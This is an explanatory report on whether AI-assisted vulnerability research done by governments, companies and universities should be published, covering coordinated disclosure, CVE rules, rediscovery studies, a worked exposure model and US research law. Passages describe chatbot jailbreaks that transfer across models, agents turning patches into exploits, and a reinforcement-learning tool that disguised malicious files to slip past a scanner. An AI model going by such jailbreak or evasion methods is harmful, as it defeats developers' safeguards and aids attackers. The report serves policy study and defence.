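# Public-private research on AI and cybersecurity, and whether to publish its findings

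## What counts as a security discovery, and who takes part

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a computer system that lets someone make it do what its owner forbids, such as handing over another person's files or running a program an intruder chooses. An exploit is working code, or a method, that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. People have long looked for vulnerabilities by reading code and by feeding programs malformed input until something breaks. They now also use AI agents, which are programs in which a large language model plans the search, runs the tools and reads the results.

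Governments, companies and universities do much of this work together, using AI to find flaws in software and looking for flaws in AI systems themselves. When a joint project finds a flaw, the partners have to decide whom to tell, when, and whether to ever tell the public. The decision is hard because a description that helps someone fix the flaw also helps someone exploit it.

### Three meanings of open-sourcing security research

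Open-source software has source code, the text programmers write, that anyone may read, change and reuse. People who talk about open-sourcing security research may mean publishing a vulnerability that an AI found in ordinary software, publishing a flaw in an AI system, or releasing the tools and models that find such flaws. An argument that works for one of these often fails for another, mostly because the remedies differ.

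The security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to find a vulnerability in PHP, the open-source language that runs a large number of websites, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026). A vulnerability in ordinary software like PHP sits in particular lines of code. Once someone rewrites those lines, every server whose operator installs the new version is safe from that flaw. Publishing the flaw is most dangerous before a patch exists, and the danger shrinks as operators install the patch, though it seldom reaches zero.

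A researcher might also find a jailbreak, a form of words that gets a chatbot to give instructions its developer trained it to refuse. This behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights set during training, so there is no faulty line of code to rewrite. The developer can train the model further or put a filter in front of it. Either step makes the jailbreak less likely to work, but a slightly different wording may still succeed. If the developer has published the weights, the copies people have already downloaded keep the weakness permanently. A developer that runs the model only on its own servers can change the system for everybody at once, without users having to install anything, which PHP's programmers cannot do. Some parts of an AI product, such as the code that lets a model open files, are ordinary software and take ordinary patches.

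A jailbreak can also work on models from several companies. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a design for a common reporting form, point to "universal" flaws that affect many general-purpose models at once. A company that receives a report does not by default pass it to its competitors, so publishing a flaw after one company has fixed it may expose the others. *FLARE-AI* also defines "flaw" more broadly than software security does, as any condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not an attacker is involved.

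Releasing a tool that finds flaws is different from disclosing a flaw. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, required teams in its AI Cyber Challenge to publish the flaw-finding systems they had built. Such a release need not reveal any particular flaw, but it lets people search for flaws in any program they choose, including programs whose developers have never heard of the tool. No patch can undo the release, and nobody can recall the copies. Defenders get the tool too, and unlike attackers, they have the right to change the code they defend.

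Computer scientists were already arguing about this sort of release in 2018. That year, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Axios that one reason to suppress a finding would be that it was hard to discover but easy to reproduce. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* contrasted his view with that of researchers who would publish. A trained flaw-finding model fits his description fairly well, since it is expensive to train but not to copy. A single software vulnerability also fits, but only until it is patched.

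### From discovery to installation

Suppose a university researcher points an AI agent at an open-source library that opens image files, and the agent produces an image that crashes it. The library is used in browsers, phones and hospital systems. A long-running guide from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and software makers deal with each other, explains what should happen in such cases. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment, with different people acting at each step.

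The researcher, as finder, writes a report. It normally includes a proof of concept, a minimal exploit that shows the vulnerability is real; here, the image that causes the crash is a start. The researcher sends the report privately to the library's maintainers, who look after the open-source project and accept changes to it. For a commercial product, the report would go to the vendor. If nobody replies, or if the flaw affects many products, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC or the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian body that helps protect American networks. The maintainers or the coordinator then check that the report is correct and decide how urgent it is.

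The researcher could instead choose full disclosure, which means publishing the vulnerability in detail at once, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* reports that supporters of full disclosure believe customers should know the true state of what they use so that they can press the maker and protect themselves, and that other researchers need the details to confirm the finding. The opposite extreme is no disclosure, which companies sometimes enforce with non-disclosure agreements. Between these extremes, a vendor may tell only its own customers, though this hardly works for open-source software because nobody has a list of the users. Or the finder may announce the problem but hold back the proof of concept, to slow down people who would write exploits.

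Most institutions now recommend coordinated disclosure, which means telling the software's maker first and publishing after a patch or an agreed deadline. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, encourages it for most open-source projects in its *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures*. Coordinated disclosure depends on an embargo, the period in which those told of a vulnerability agree to keep it secret. During the embargo, the maintainers write the patch, the researcher confirms that it works, and companies that build the software into their own products may prepare to ship the patched version.

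Leaks can end an embargo early, and CERT/CC warns that they become more likely as more parties are involved and the secret is kept longer. In a hypothetical case where each of 50 organisations independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that none does is 0.99^50, or about 61%. With ten organisations, it is about 90%. But any organisation left out has to begin its response on the day of publication, with no time to prepare.

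The other danger is rediscovery, when a second party independently finds the same vulnerability. This happened with PHP, when the security company Wiz found the same flaw as Calif. In July 2026, CISA and agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom advised makers and researchers, in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), to adjust the embargo together but publish without undue delay, since a long embargo does not stop an attacker who already knows about the flaw.

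The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier during this period, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. CVE-2020-5229, for example, is a cryptographic weakness that became serious as computers got faster. The non-profit organisation MITRE launched the programme in 1999 with US federal sponsorship. By 2025 it had more than 460 numbering authorities, the organisations entitled to issue identifiers, according to MeriTalk, a news service on government technology. They include software companies, open-source foundations and national response teams. The US government has always been the programme's only funder, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* gives this as a reason for other countries to start paying.

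The CVE Program's current rules, *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), give the first opportunity to assign an identifier to the authority whose scope fits best, often the software's maker. A maker cannot block an identifier simply by refusing to assign one. If the reported vulnerability is already public and the maker's authority declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, direct another authority to assign the identifier. A researcher who cannot reach the maker can apply directly to MITRE, which acts as an authority of last resort. Once an authority has disclosed a vulnerability, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72.

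The CVE list covers only public flaws, because an authority may not assign an identifier to a vulnerability that it means to keep private unless it expects somebody else to disclose it. The list therefore omits flaws that a company fixes quietly or that an intelligence agency keeps for its own use. The CVE Program forbids authorities to base their decisions on the type of technology alone, so a mistake in the code around an AI model can get an identifier like any other. But authorities should not ordinarily count bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability. On a plain reading, that excludes many jailbreaks that get past a content filter, though authorities that cannot reach a clear decision should lean towards assigning an identifier.

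The growing number of identifiers is straining the system. IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) reports more than 67,000 published by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year, and attributes the growth to AI-assisted research.

On the agreed day, the maintainers release the patch, and they, the researcher and any coordinator publish advisories. CISA's stated goal in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* is for the agency, the maker and the reporter to publish at the same time. CISA and its partners ask makers to avoid silent fixes, which are not mentioned in the release notes, because users are much less likely to install an update when they do not know why it matters.

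The operators of the browsers, phones and hospital systems, who have not been involved until now, then have to install the patch, and many are slow. Almost two months after the 2014 disclosure of Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, 3% of the secure sites among the million most popular on the web were still vulnerable. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure from older research, along with findings that even critical systems can stay unpatched for months or years.

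### Why the patch reveals the flaw

Suppose an image library sets aside 256 bytes of memory for a picture's title, then copies in as many bytes as the file lists for the title's length. A longer title overwrites neighbouring memory, which an attacker may be able to use to take control of the program. The patch adds one line that stops the copy if the title is longer than 256 bytes. Anyone who compares the old and new versions can tell from that line where the mistake is and what sort of file triggers it. Every machine still running the old version is vulnerable to such a file.

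With open-source software the comparison takes no skill, because the changed lines are public. They may also be public before the vulnerability is disclosed. *PoCEvolve* (2026) is based on the observation that the patch and the public disclosure rarely come at the same time. The tool it describes reads the commit (the recorded change to the code) that fixed a vulnerability, identifies the type of mistake and the functions affected, writes a vulnerability report, and uses the report to generate candidate exploits. Running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, it raised the success rate of an earlier exploit generator from 48.4% to 58.4%.

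Commercial software usually reaches users as machine code, without the names and comments that make source code readable. Comparing two versions used to take an expert days or weeks. Wijayadi and colleagues tested how much AI agents have shortened this work. They took 100 old vulnerabilities from 53 open-source projects, compiled each program before and after its fix, and gave agents both compiled versions without source code or a description. An agent counted as recovering the vulnerability if it produced an input that triggered the failure in the old version but not in the new one. It got credit for an exploit only if it broke into a running copy of the old program and read a secret file.

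OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 recovered 88% of the vulnerabilities and exploited 20%. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 recovered 85% and exploited 6%, while Kimi Code with Kimi K3 recovered 64% and exploited none. To measure the patch's effect, the researchers ran Codex on 20 of the tasks with and without the patched version. It exploited five with the patch and two without, though the sample is small. The main exploit figures probably also overstate what an attacker could do, since Codex could repeat only two of its 20 successes once the researchers switched on standard protections that many real programs carry. The recovery figures are harder to discount. Agents can now usually work out what a patch fixed, a step that used to give operators time to install it.

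### The parties and what they want

AI developers want to show that their models help defenders, and they have a commercial interest in being believed. They also want to keep the same abilities from attackers. Wijayadi and colleagues, for example, ran their main tests under trusted-access programmes, with the models' usual safeguards off. OpenAI has also proposed a procedure for serious flaws in widely used software. Organisations would get early notice based on their protective role, how long they need to act and whether they can handle sensitive information, and the software's maintainers would make the final decision.

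A well-publicised discovery is good advertising for a security firm. Firms also profit from early notice, because they can write filtering rules for their customers during the embargo, before attacks begin. Some firms and many individual researchers earn money from bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities.

University groups need to publish, and others need enough detail to check their results. One way to avoid a conflict between publishing and keeping unpatched vulnerabilities secret is to work on vulnerabilities that already have patches, as Wijayadi and colleagues did. Researchers who test live products also want safe harbour, a promise that the maker will not sue or ban them for testing in good faith within stated rules. CISA and its partners recommend that makers offer it.

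Maintainers want correct reports, preferably with a fix attached, and time to deal with them. Many are volunteers, and for them a convincing but mistaken report can be worse than none, because someone has to spend an evening proving it wrong.

Civilian cyber agencies care more about whether important machines get patched than about any single finding. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports an October 2026 speech in which Jay Gazlay, who oversees vulnerability management at CISA, said that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored" and urged federal agencies to concentrate on internet-facing systems and on flaws with demonstrated exploitation. He also wanted proof of impact before telling anyone to act, which leaves a civilian agency asking for an exploit that it would not want published.

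Intelligence agencies have a reason to keep vulnerabilities secret, because they exploit them to break into foreign systems and can't use them once they are patched. But they also have to protect their own government, which runs much of the same software. The United States weighs these interests in its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw or retain it. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that this process must change because of the coming flood of AI-found vulnerabilities. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, vulnerabilities that researchers bring to CISA for coordinated disclosure do not go through the process, which matters to anyone deciding whether to report to a government at all. The National Security Agency conducts electronic espionage, but it also joined CISA in the July guide on working with researchers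 (NSA, 2026). The guide recommends that makers of products built for government run disclosure programmes too, but without public disclosure.

CERT/CC reduces vulnerability disclosure to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do with this knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when? For comparing joint projects, it is more useful to ask who learned of the finding first, and who decided whether and when to publish it. These can be different people. In the case of the image library, the researcher learned first and the maintainers set the date, though the researcher could have overruled them at any time by publishing. A government laboratory that tests an unreleased model may be the first to learn of a weakness, while the company that owns the model decides whether anyone else learns of it.

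## The arguments for and against publishing

Anyone deciding whether to publish a security finding has to guess what defenders and attackers will do with it. People who favour openness and people who favour secrecy usually want the same outcome, but they disagree about how many attackers already know about the finding, how quickly vendors write patches, and how quickly users install them. Researchers have measured some of these things, though mostly before AI agents could find and exploit flaws.

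### The case for openness

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Security researchers extended the idea to computers and came to use "security by obscurity" as a criticism of systems whose main protection is that outsiders don't know how they work. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) concedes that obscurity helps a little, because an attacker must first work out what an undocumented system does. But it objects to relying on obscurity, because designers who count on secrecy feel safer than they are and don't hear from outsiders who would have told them about their mistakes.

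The same reasoning applies to a single flaw, which is in the code whether or not anyone describes it. Whoever finds it cannot know whether someone else found it first. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, was in public code for years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it independently within a few days of each other (Herr, Schneier and Morris, *Taking Stock*, 2017). If attackers have found a flaw and defenders have not, attackers learn nothing from its publication, while defenders get their first chance to respond. Douglas McKee, who directs vulnerability intelligence at the security firm Rapid7, makes this argument in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. He writes that capable attackers will develop their own exploit for any flaw worth the effort, whatever researchers publish.

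Publication also lets outsiders check claims. This matters particularly for AI, because outsiders can't test a company's claim that its model finds serious flaws without seeing the flaws or using the model. In Elastic's *Why we release our security research*, researchers at Endgame, a security firm that is now part of the company, gave a similar reason for releasing machine-learning models. A developer can easily build a model that fits its training examples too closely and report only its best results, but other people can detect this if they have the model.

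A published attack can change behaviour where a warning has failed to. Companies and public bodies used to release records about people, such as Netflix viewing histories and student data, after removing the names. Some researchers doubted that this protected anyone, but they had little influence. Others then showed how to identify people in the records, and Hall and colleagues credit these demonstrations with making organisations more careful. Related work produced differential privacy, a mathematical method of limiting what a set of statistics reveals about any one person. None of this helped the people whose records were already online, because nobody could take the data back.

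Software makers may also need the pressure of publication to fix flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora and three co-authors, used records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, a website that collected vulnerability reports. It found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Open-source projects patched faster than commercial vendors, and both patched severe flaws faster than minor ones. These figures describe the industry of the 2000s, before most large companies had teams to receive reports, but they explain why coordinated disclosure usually comes with a deadline. A maker that knows when the details will come out feels some of that pressure beforehand.

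The weak point in the case for openness is that it assumes people will use open material. Hall and colleagues cite Bruce Schneier, one of the researchers behind *Taking Stock*, for the point that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly. Heartbleed is evidence for both sides, since anyone could read the code but nobody reported the mistake for years.

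### The case for withholding

After someone finds a flaw, writing an exploit for it can take weeks. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, has the best pre-AI figures. It covers 207 exploits that a private research group developed between 2002 and 2016. The group finished more than 70% of them within 31 days. The median was 22 days, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). The group's members were specialists, whom the RAND researchers treated as a stand-in for a nation-state. An ordinary criminal would need longer, if he could do it at all, but a published exploit would spare him the work.

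In December 2025, attackers used a published proof of concept for React2Shell to target more than 50 organisations within hours. React2Shell was a critical flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites, and it let attackers run programs on other people's servers. McKee, who favours publishing, opens his SC Media column with this case and concedes that unskilled attackers who run code they do not understand make exploitation more likely. The case does not show how many of these organisations would have escaped if nobody had published the code, since attackers could also have written their own.

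*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, compares attacks on many vulnerabilities, some disclosed in full and others only to a limited group. Attacks on the fully disclosed vulnerabilities started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the potential targets. The total volume of attacks did not change, so full disclosure seems mainly to have moved attacks earlier, when fewer targets had installed a patch.

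They also found that full disclosure did more harm in periods when researchers reported many vulnerabilities, perhaps because attackers concentrate on times when defenders are busy. If the pattern still holds, full disclosure does more harm now that AI is multiplying the reports. But their data predate AI agents, and defenders also have new tools for sorting reports.

The delay before updates are installed varies widely between products. In a later report on the cost to the US military of keeping a stock of working cyber weapons, RAND put the average interval between minor software updates at 20 days for mobile phones and 178 days for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. Operators cannot install an update until the vendor releases it, so a publication date that suits phones may be far too early for a water company.

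AI agents have weakened one argument for withholding findings and strengthened another. Agents can usually recover a flaw from a compiled patch alone, so a maker who releases a patch without describing the flaw hides less than before. The same ability makes any public information more dangerous, because attackers need less skill to turn it into an attack. The 22-day median dates from when people had to do all of this work.

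### Whether the reasoning carries over to AI research

Most of these arguments developed around software flaws that the maker can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that people in AI borrowed conclusions from the debate over such flaws without establishing that they fit. They ask whether published research will be more useful to attackers or to defenders, which depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether people outside science would have discovered the same thing independently. Publishing software vulnerabilities often helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe hold that nobody can assume this for AI research, and that the field should also look to neighbouring sciences for its publication rules.

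Publishing a finding helps attackers who can follow a method but could not have invented it. It makes no difference to those who already have the knowledge or could easily produce it, or to those who could not use it even with instructions. The number of attackers it helps matters more than how dangerous the finding sounds. A jailbreak that any patient user could find adds little to what attackers can do, while a trained flaw-finding model adds a lot because very few attackers could have trained one.

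In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to write fake news and phishing messages at scale. The Endgame researchers, writing days later in the Elastic post, were sympathetic but torn. They thought that governments could reproduce GPT-2 anyway, but that this was no reason to give it to every amateur. They also pointed out that convincing machine-written text exploits human trust, which can't be patched like software. Teaching users to be suspicious of links is slow, and there will always be people new to the internet who haven't learned this. The researchers suggested that authors who think a model is dangerous should be able to submit it for review, and that reviewers who agree should publish a report with a plan for limiting the harm.

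They had usually chosen to release their own work. One project used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to alter malicious files until a machine-learning virus scanner let them through. They released it for several reasons. The target was a model they had built to resemble commercial scanners, so the attack did not expose a flaw in any particular product. They published the best defence they knew alongside the attack. And criminals already had much easier ways to get past a scanner. This last reason again concerns the middle group, because a difficult new method does not help attackers much if they have an easy old one. It may stop applying if defenders block the easy method and leave the published one as the best available.

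Hall and colleagues start from the opposite presumption, that transparency usually helps, but they still find ways in which AI differs, one of which is training data. A security researcher can normally publish a system's design without publishing the private records inside it, but a trained model's behaviour comes from its data, so fully disclosing how it works may expose other people's information. The data also make it harder to decide whom to tell about a flaw. If a researcher finds that a model repeats passages memorised in training, the model's maker, the data's owner and the people the data describe may all have a claim to hear first, and they may want different things done.

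Another difference is that publishing details of the measures developers use to train and filter models can make a system less useful, because people who know which score it optimises can aim at that score. Hall and colleagues know of no good equivalent in computer security. They still favour giving outside researchers access, with graded disclosure in which the affected parties hear first and the public later. Shevlane and Dafoe would probably object to the assumption that the public should always be told. When a flaw has no reliable fix, waiting does not make publication safe.

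### How often two people find the same flaw

The case against publishing a flaw depends heavily on how likely someone else is to find it. Two 2017 studies produced quite different estimates of that likelihood.

Herr and colleagues collected records of 2,679 serious vulnerabilities in four open-source products. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties had reported it independently. One of those parties could be the maker's own staff or automated testing system.

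| Product | Years | Serious flaws in sample | Reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Most rediscovery happened early. A second party reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws and 13.9% of the Android flaws within a month of the first report, and 9.5% and 20.2% within three months. Embargoes typically run for weeks or a few months, so someone else could find a flaw before its embargo ends.

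The first version of the paper gave higher numbers, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported as 15 to 20%. After other researchers objected, the team checked the Chrome records by hand and removed duplicates that came from Google's testing software reporting the same flaw to itself or from one person filing twice.

The corrected figures may still be too low. Once a flaw is public, a second finder has no reason to report it, so later rediscoveries go uncounted. Records are also incomplete, and OpenSSL's own list credits only one finder for Heartbleed. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for other companies, told the researchers that its rate was 16.9% for the most severe flaws and above 25% for the next two grades down. On the other hand, when a well-known researcher publishes several flaws in one product, others look there too, so their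 finds aren't strictly independent.

Ablon and Bogart studied the question from the position of someone who keeps flaws secret. They counted how many flaws in the research group's private collection became public in a given period, then removed those flaws, added the group's new finds and repeated the count for the next period. The median share that became public was 5.7% for one-year periods and 0.87% for 90-day periods. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40%. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years, though a quarter became public within about a year and a half.

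Differences between the collections explain some of the gap. A group that supplies attackers picks flaws that are useful and likely to last, while the public records also contain shallow ones that several people will find. The RAND sample was also small. Herr and colleagues note that only 61% of it had reliable dates, which leaves about 127 flaws, or nine a year. They particularly reject the 90-day figure because it is so far below what they found in Chrome and Android.

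Neither dataset would include a foreign intelligence service that found the same flaw and kept quiet about it, which is the kind of rediscovery defenders fear most. Herr and colleagues counted people who reported a flaw to its maker, and most of them are not attackers. Ablon compared one private collection with public knowledge. She lists this as a caveat and notes that comparing several private collections would be ideal.

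Both studies also predate AI agents, and there appears to be no comparable count from 2025 or 2026. AI probably makes rediscovery more common. Herr and colleagues observed that a widely available testing tool makes rediscovery more likely because attackers can run it too, and the same should hold for a model that anyone can rent. Calif and Wiz each found the same PHP flaw in 2026, which fits this pattern, but one case is not enough to estimate a rate. AI could also lower the rate if software makers run the same agents on their code first and remove the flaws that are easiest to find.

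### A worked example

In a simple model for comparing the choices, 10,000 servers run a program with a newly found flaw, and the program's maker needs 30 days to write a patch. After the maker releases the patch, operators update half of the remaining unpatched servers every 30 days, leaving 5,000 unpatched after 30 days and 2,500 after 60. Attackers learn of the flaw on the day somebody publishes it and can use it immediately. The unit of harm is the server-day, which is one vulnerable server exposed for one day to attackers who know about the flaw.

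If the finder waits and publishes together with the patch, 10,000 servers are exposed at first, and that number halves every 30 days. With steady halving, the average server stays vulnerable for 30 ÷ ln 2 days, or about 43.3, so the 10,000 servers accumulate about 433,000 server-days of exposure.

If the finder publishes immediately, all 10,000 servers are also exposed during the 30 days when no patch exists. That adds 300,000 server-days of exposure, for a total of about 733,000.

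Suppose that the finder tells nobody, the maker never writes a patch, and operators retire the program after two years. Attackers then learn of the flaw only by finding it themselves. If they do, every server is exposed from that day until the program is retired. With a constant daily chance λ of rediscovery and a period of T days, the expected exposure per server is T − (1 − e^(−λT))/λ days. For T = 730, this equals the 43.3 days for release with the patch when λ ≈ 0.00017, which is about 0.5% a month or 6% a year.

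As a rough check, at 6% a year, attackers have about a 12% chance of finding the flaw within two years. If they find it, they have on average about a year left to use it, so the expected time they can use it is about 43 days (12% of a year).

| Choice | Expected server-days exposed |
|---|---|
| Publish immediately | 733,000 |
| Publish with the patch | 433,000 |
| Silence, rediscovery at 5.7% a year (Ablon) | 412,000 |
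| Silence, rediscovery at 10.8% a year (Herr and colleagues, Chrome) | 774,000 |
| Silence, rediscovery at 21.9% a year (Herr and colleagues, Android) | 1,540,000 |

So silence is roughly as good as release on the lowest available estimate of the rediscovery rate and clearly worse on the others. At Android's rate, it is worse than publishing without a patch. But the model should use the rate of rediscovery by attackers, which nobody has measured. If only one rediscoverer in ten is an attacker, Android's 21.9% becomes about 2% a year, and silence is better than release.

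The two-year limit makes silence look better than it is, though. If the program is still in use when the two years end and somebody then publishes the flaw with a patch, the 433,000 server-days still follow, in addition to whatever attackers did in the meantime. Silence is then worse than publishing at the start, whatever the rate of rediscovery. It is a defensible way to protect users only if the flaw will stay secret until the software is no longer used. Secrets also get out by theft. The Shadow Brokers, an anonymous group, published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency, and one of the exposed flaws made possible the WannaCry worm of 2017, a program that spread by itself and locked people's files.

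Slow installation of patches strengthens the case against publishing. If the number of unpatched servers halved every 178 days, the interval that RAND gave for updates to industrial control systems, releasing the patch would lead to about 2.6 million server-days of exposure. Keeping the flaw secret would then be better unless attackers had more than about a one-in-three chance each year of finding it. This is only an illustration, because an update interval is not an installation rate, but it shows why people who maintain power stations may be more wary of publication than people who maintain browsers.

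The model also assumes that operators can do nothing until the patch arrives, but they can often switch off a feature or filter out suspicious traffic. If such a workaround protects 40% of the servers during the 30 days before the patch, immediate publication leads to 180,000 server-days of exposure in that period instead of 300,000. An embargo leads to none if attackers do not know about the flaw, and the full 300,000 if they do. Immediate publication is therefore better whenever the chance that attackers already know is above 60%. If somebody has seen attacks under way, that chance is 100%, and the argument for immediate publication becomes very strong.

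An embargo can expose servers less than immediate publication does, even if makers patch more slowly without public pressure. If Arora's ratio applied here, a maker who patches in 30 days under public pressure might take 75 days without it. Even if rediscovery matched Android's first-month rate of 13.9% and every rediscoverer were an attacker, the expected exposure over those 75 days would be about 124,000 server-days, compared with 300,000 under immediate publication. The embargo fails if the maker never patches, but a deadline is an easy way to protect against that.

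The count treats all servers as equally valuable and all attackers as equally able. It leaves out what other programmers learn from a published flaw and the intelligence a government gathers by keeping one secret. It also assumes that a patch and a working exploit become available on the same day, which is disputed in the debate over proof-of-concept code.

### Publishing the exploit itself

A finder who agrees to publish a flaw still has to decide whether to include code that exploits it. Defenders can learn from a written description that an attack is possible, but they want the code because they need the attack itself to test whether their filters catch it. McKee argues in the SC Media column that AI has made such code more valuable, because security vendors can now give a proof of concept to a model and get detection rules within seconds. He gives no measurements, and Rapid7 has a stake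 in the question because it owns Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made exploits.

In the worked example, the maker could publish the patch while the finder withholds the exploit. If attackers need 22 days to write their own, about 6,000 of the 10,000 servers are still vulnerable when they finish. Withholding the exploit then reduces exposure from 433,000 server-days to about 260,000, a drop of about 170,000. If AI agents cut the attackers' work to a single day, the drop is only about 10,000. On these assumptions, faster exploit-writing removes most of the benefit of withholding.

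AI agents that can write exploits also remove some of the benefit of publishing them. A defender with the same agents can produce a test exploit privately and has less need of someone else's. Much then depends on who has access to good agents and the staff to run them. Large security vendors and well-funded attackers have both. A small hospital has neither, but it can buy filters from a vendor. Unskilled attackers still gain the most from finished code.

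Tests by Wijayadi and colleagues showed that agents are still better at identifying the flaw a patch fixed than at exploiting it. Someone who finds a flaw can therefore publish an input that only crashes the old version. Operators can use it to check whether they have installed the patch, while attackers still have to do the harder work of turning the crash into an attack. How long that remains difficult will vary from flaw to flaw. For a simple mistake in a website's login code, the input that demonstrates the flaw may already be the attack.

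## The legal forms of joint research, and who may publish under each

Researchers who work alone can publish whenever they choose, but those on a joint project are often bound by an agreement the partners signed before there were any findings. US agencies can choose from several kinds of agreement, each with its own rules on money, inventions and publication. The rules on inventions and publication can favour different parties. For example, a university can own everything it invents on a project and still need an official's permission to write about it.

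### Grants and who owns the inventions

A federal grant pays a university or other outside body for research that an agency wants done but is not buying for its own use. The agency largely leaves the researchers alone. Under a cooperative agreement, the agency also pays, but its staff take a substantial part in the work, for example by helping to choose which systems the researchers will attack. Under either form, researchers can normally publish without the agency's permission, and many agencies require the resulting papers to be free to read.

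Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, now part of *Title 35* of the U.S. Code, a university, other non-profit body or small company may keep title to anything patentable that its people conceive, or first make work, on a federally funded project. It has to report the invention to the agency, decide within two years of the report whether to keep title, and apply for a patent on time. Otherwise, the government may take title. Even if the organisation keeps title, the government gets a free and irrevocable licence to use the invention anywhere in the world. The Act covers research contracts as well as grants, and under a 1987 executive order, agencies are to offer large companies similar terms.

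Agencies can write exceptions into an agreement, and one of them could apply to offensive security research. It lets an agency restrict or remove a university's ownership if an authority that conducts foreign intelligence or counter-intelligence decides that the ownership would endanger the security of that work. Agencies must send the Secretary of Commerce their reasoning for using any of the other exceptions within 30 days of the award, but this one is exempt.

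The agency can also "march in", meaning it can make the owner license the invention to someone else, for instance if the owner is doing too little to bring it into use. According to *Section by Section Analysis of the Bayh Dole Act* (2026) by UNeMed, the University of Nebraska Medical Center's licensing office, such decisions can stay on hold until the owner has exhausted its appeals. March-in is therefore a poor way to get a security tool to defenders quickly.

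Bayh-Dole matters more for tools than for flaws, because a new method of finding flaws may be patentable, but a flaw itself, such as an image library mishandling long titles, is not. The Act also affects when researchers publish. American law gives inventors a year after publication to apply for a patent, but many other countries give none, so a university or sponsor that wants foreign patents will ask the authors to wait until it has filed. Most of the short publication delays in university research contracts exist for this reason, not for security.

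### Unclassified research and the right to publish

The main federal protection for publication is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in September 1985. His administration worried that the Soviet Union and its allies were acquiring American technology, partly from universities. But a National Academy of Sciences study under Dale Corson had concluded that universities and open publication were a minor source of that technology.

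The directive, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), applies to "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish. It excludes proprietary research and product development. If national security requires an agency to control the results, the agency must classify them. It must consider classification before making the award, and it reviews the work periodically afterwards. If the results are not classified, the agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report the work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

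That last phrase is a wide exception. Soon after the directive came out, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole. It noted that the memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive did not mention any need to preserve openness or to be cautious about controlling unclassified information. The directive is also not a law, so a president could withdraw it. The Defense Department has reaffirmed it, though, in a memorandum to the military departments that the Association of American Universities published as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

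The statutes covered by the exception include export-control law, which can require a licence before anyone sends certain technical information abroad or shows it to a foreign national in the United States. Fundamental research is exempt, but only if the researchers are free to publish. Carnegie Mellon University (2018) explains in its guide for companies that it would lose the exemption if it accepted more than a short review by the sponsor. Some of its foreign staff and students might then need licences to see the material on their own projects. The risk of losing the exemption probably protects publication more reliably than the directive does, because it gives universities a practical reason to refuse secrecy even when a sponsor offers a lot of money.

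It is less clear how the definition of fundamental research applies to research on flaws. Researchers ordinarily publish a paper on a new way of finding flaws, but they don't ordinarily publish a list of unpatched flaws in named products, at least for the first few months. An embargo that the researchers chose themselves probably does not harm a project's status, because the sponsor did not impose it. If the contract lets the sponsor decide when the embargo ends, the case for calling the work fundamental research is much weaker.

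### Procurement contracts, other transactions and prizes

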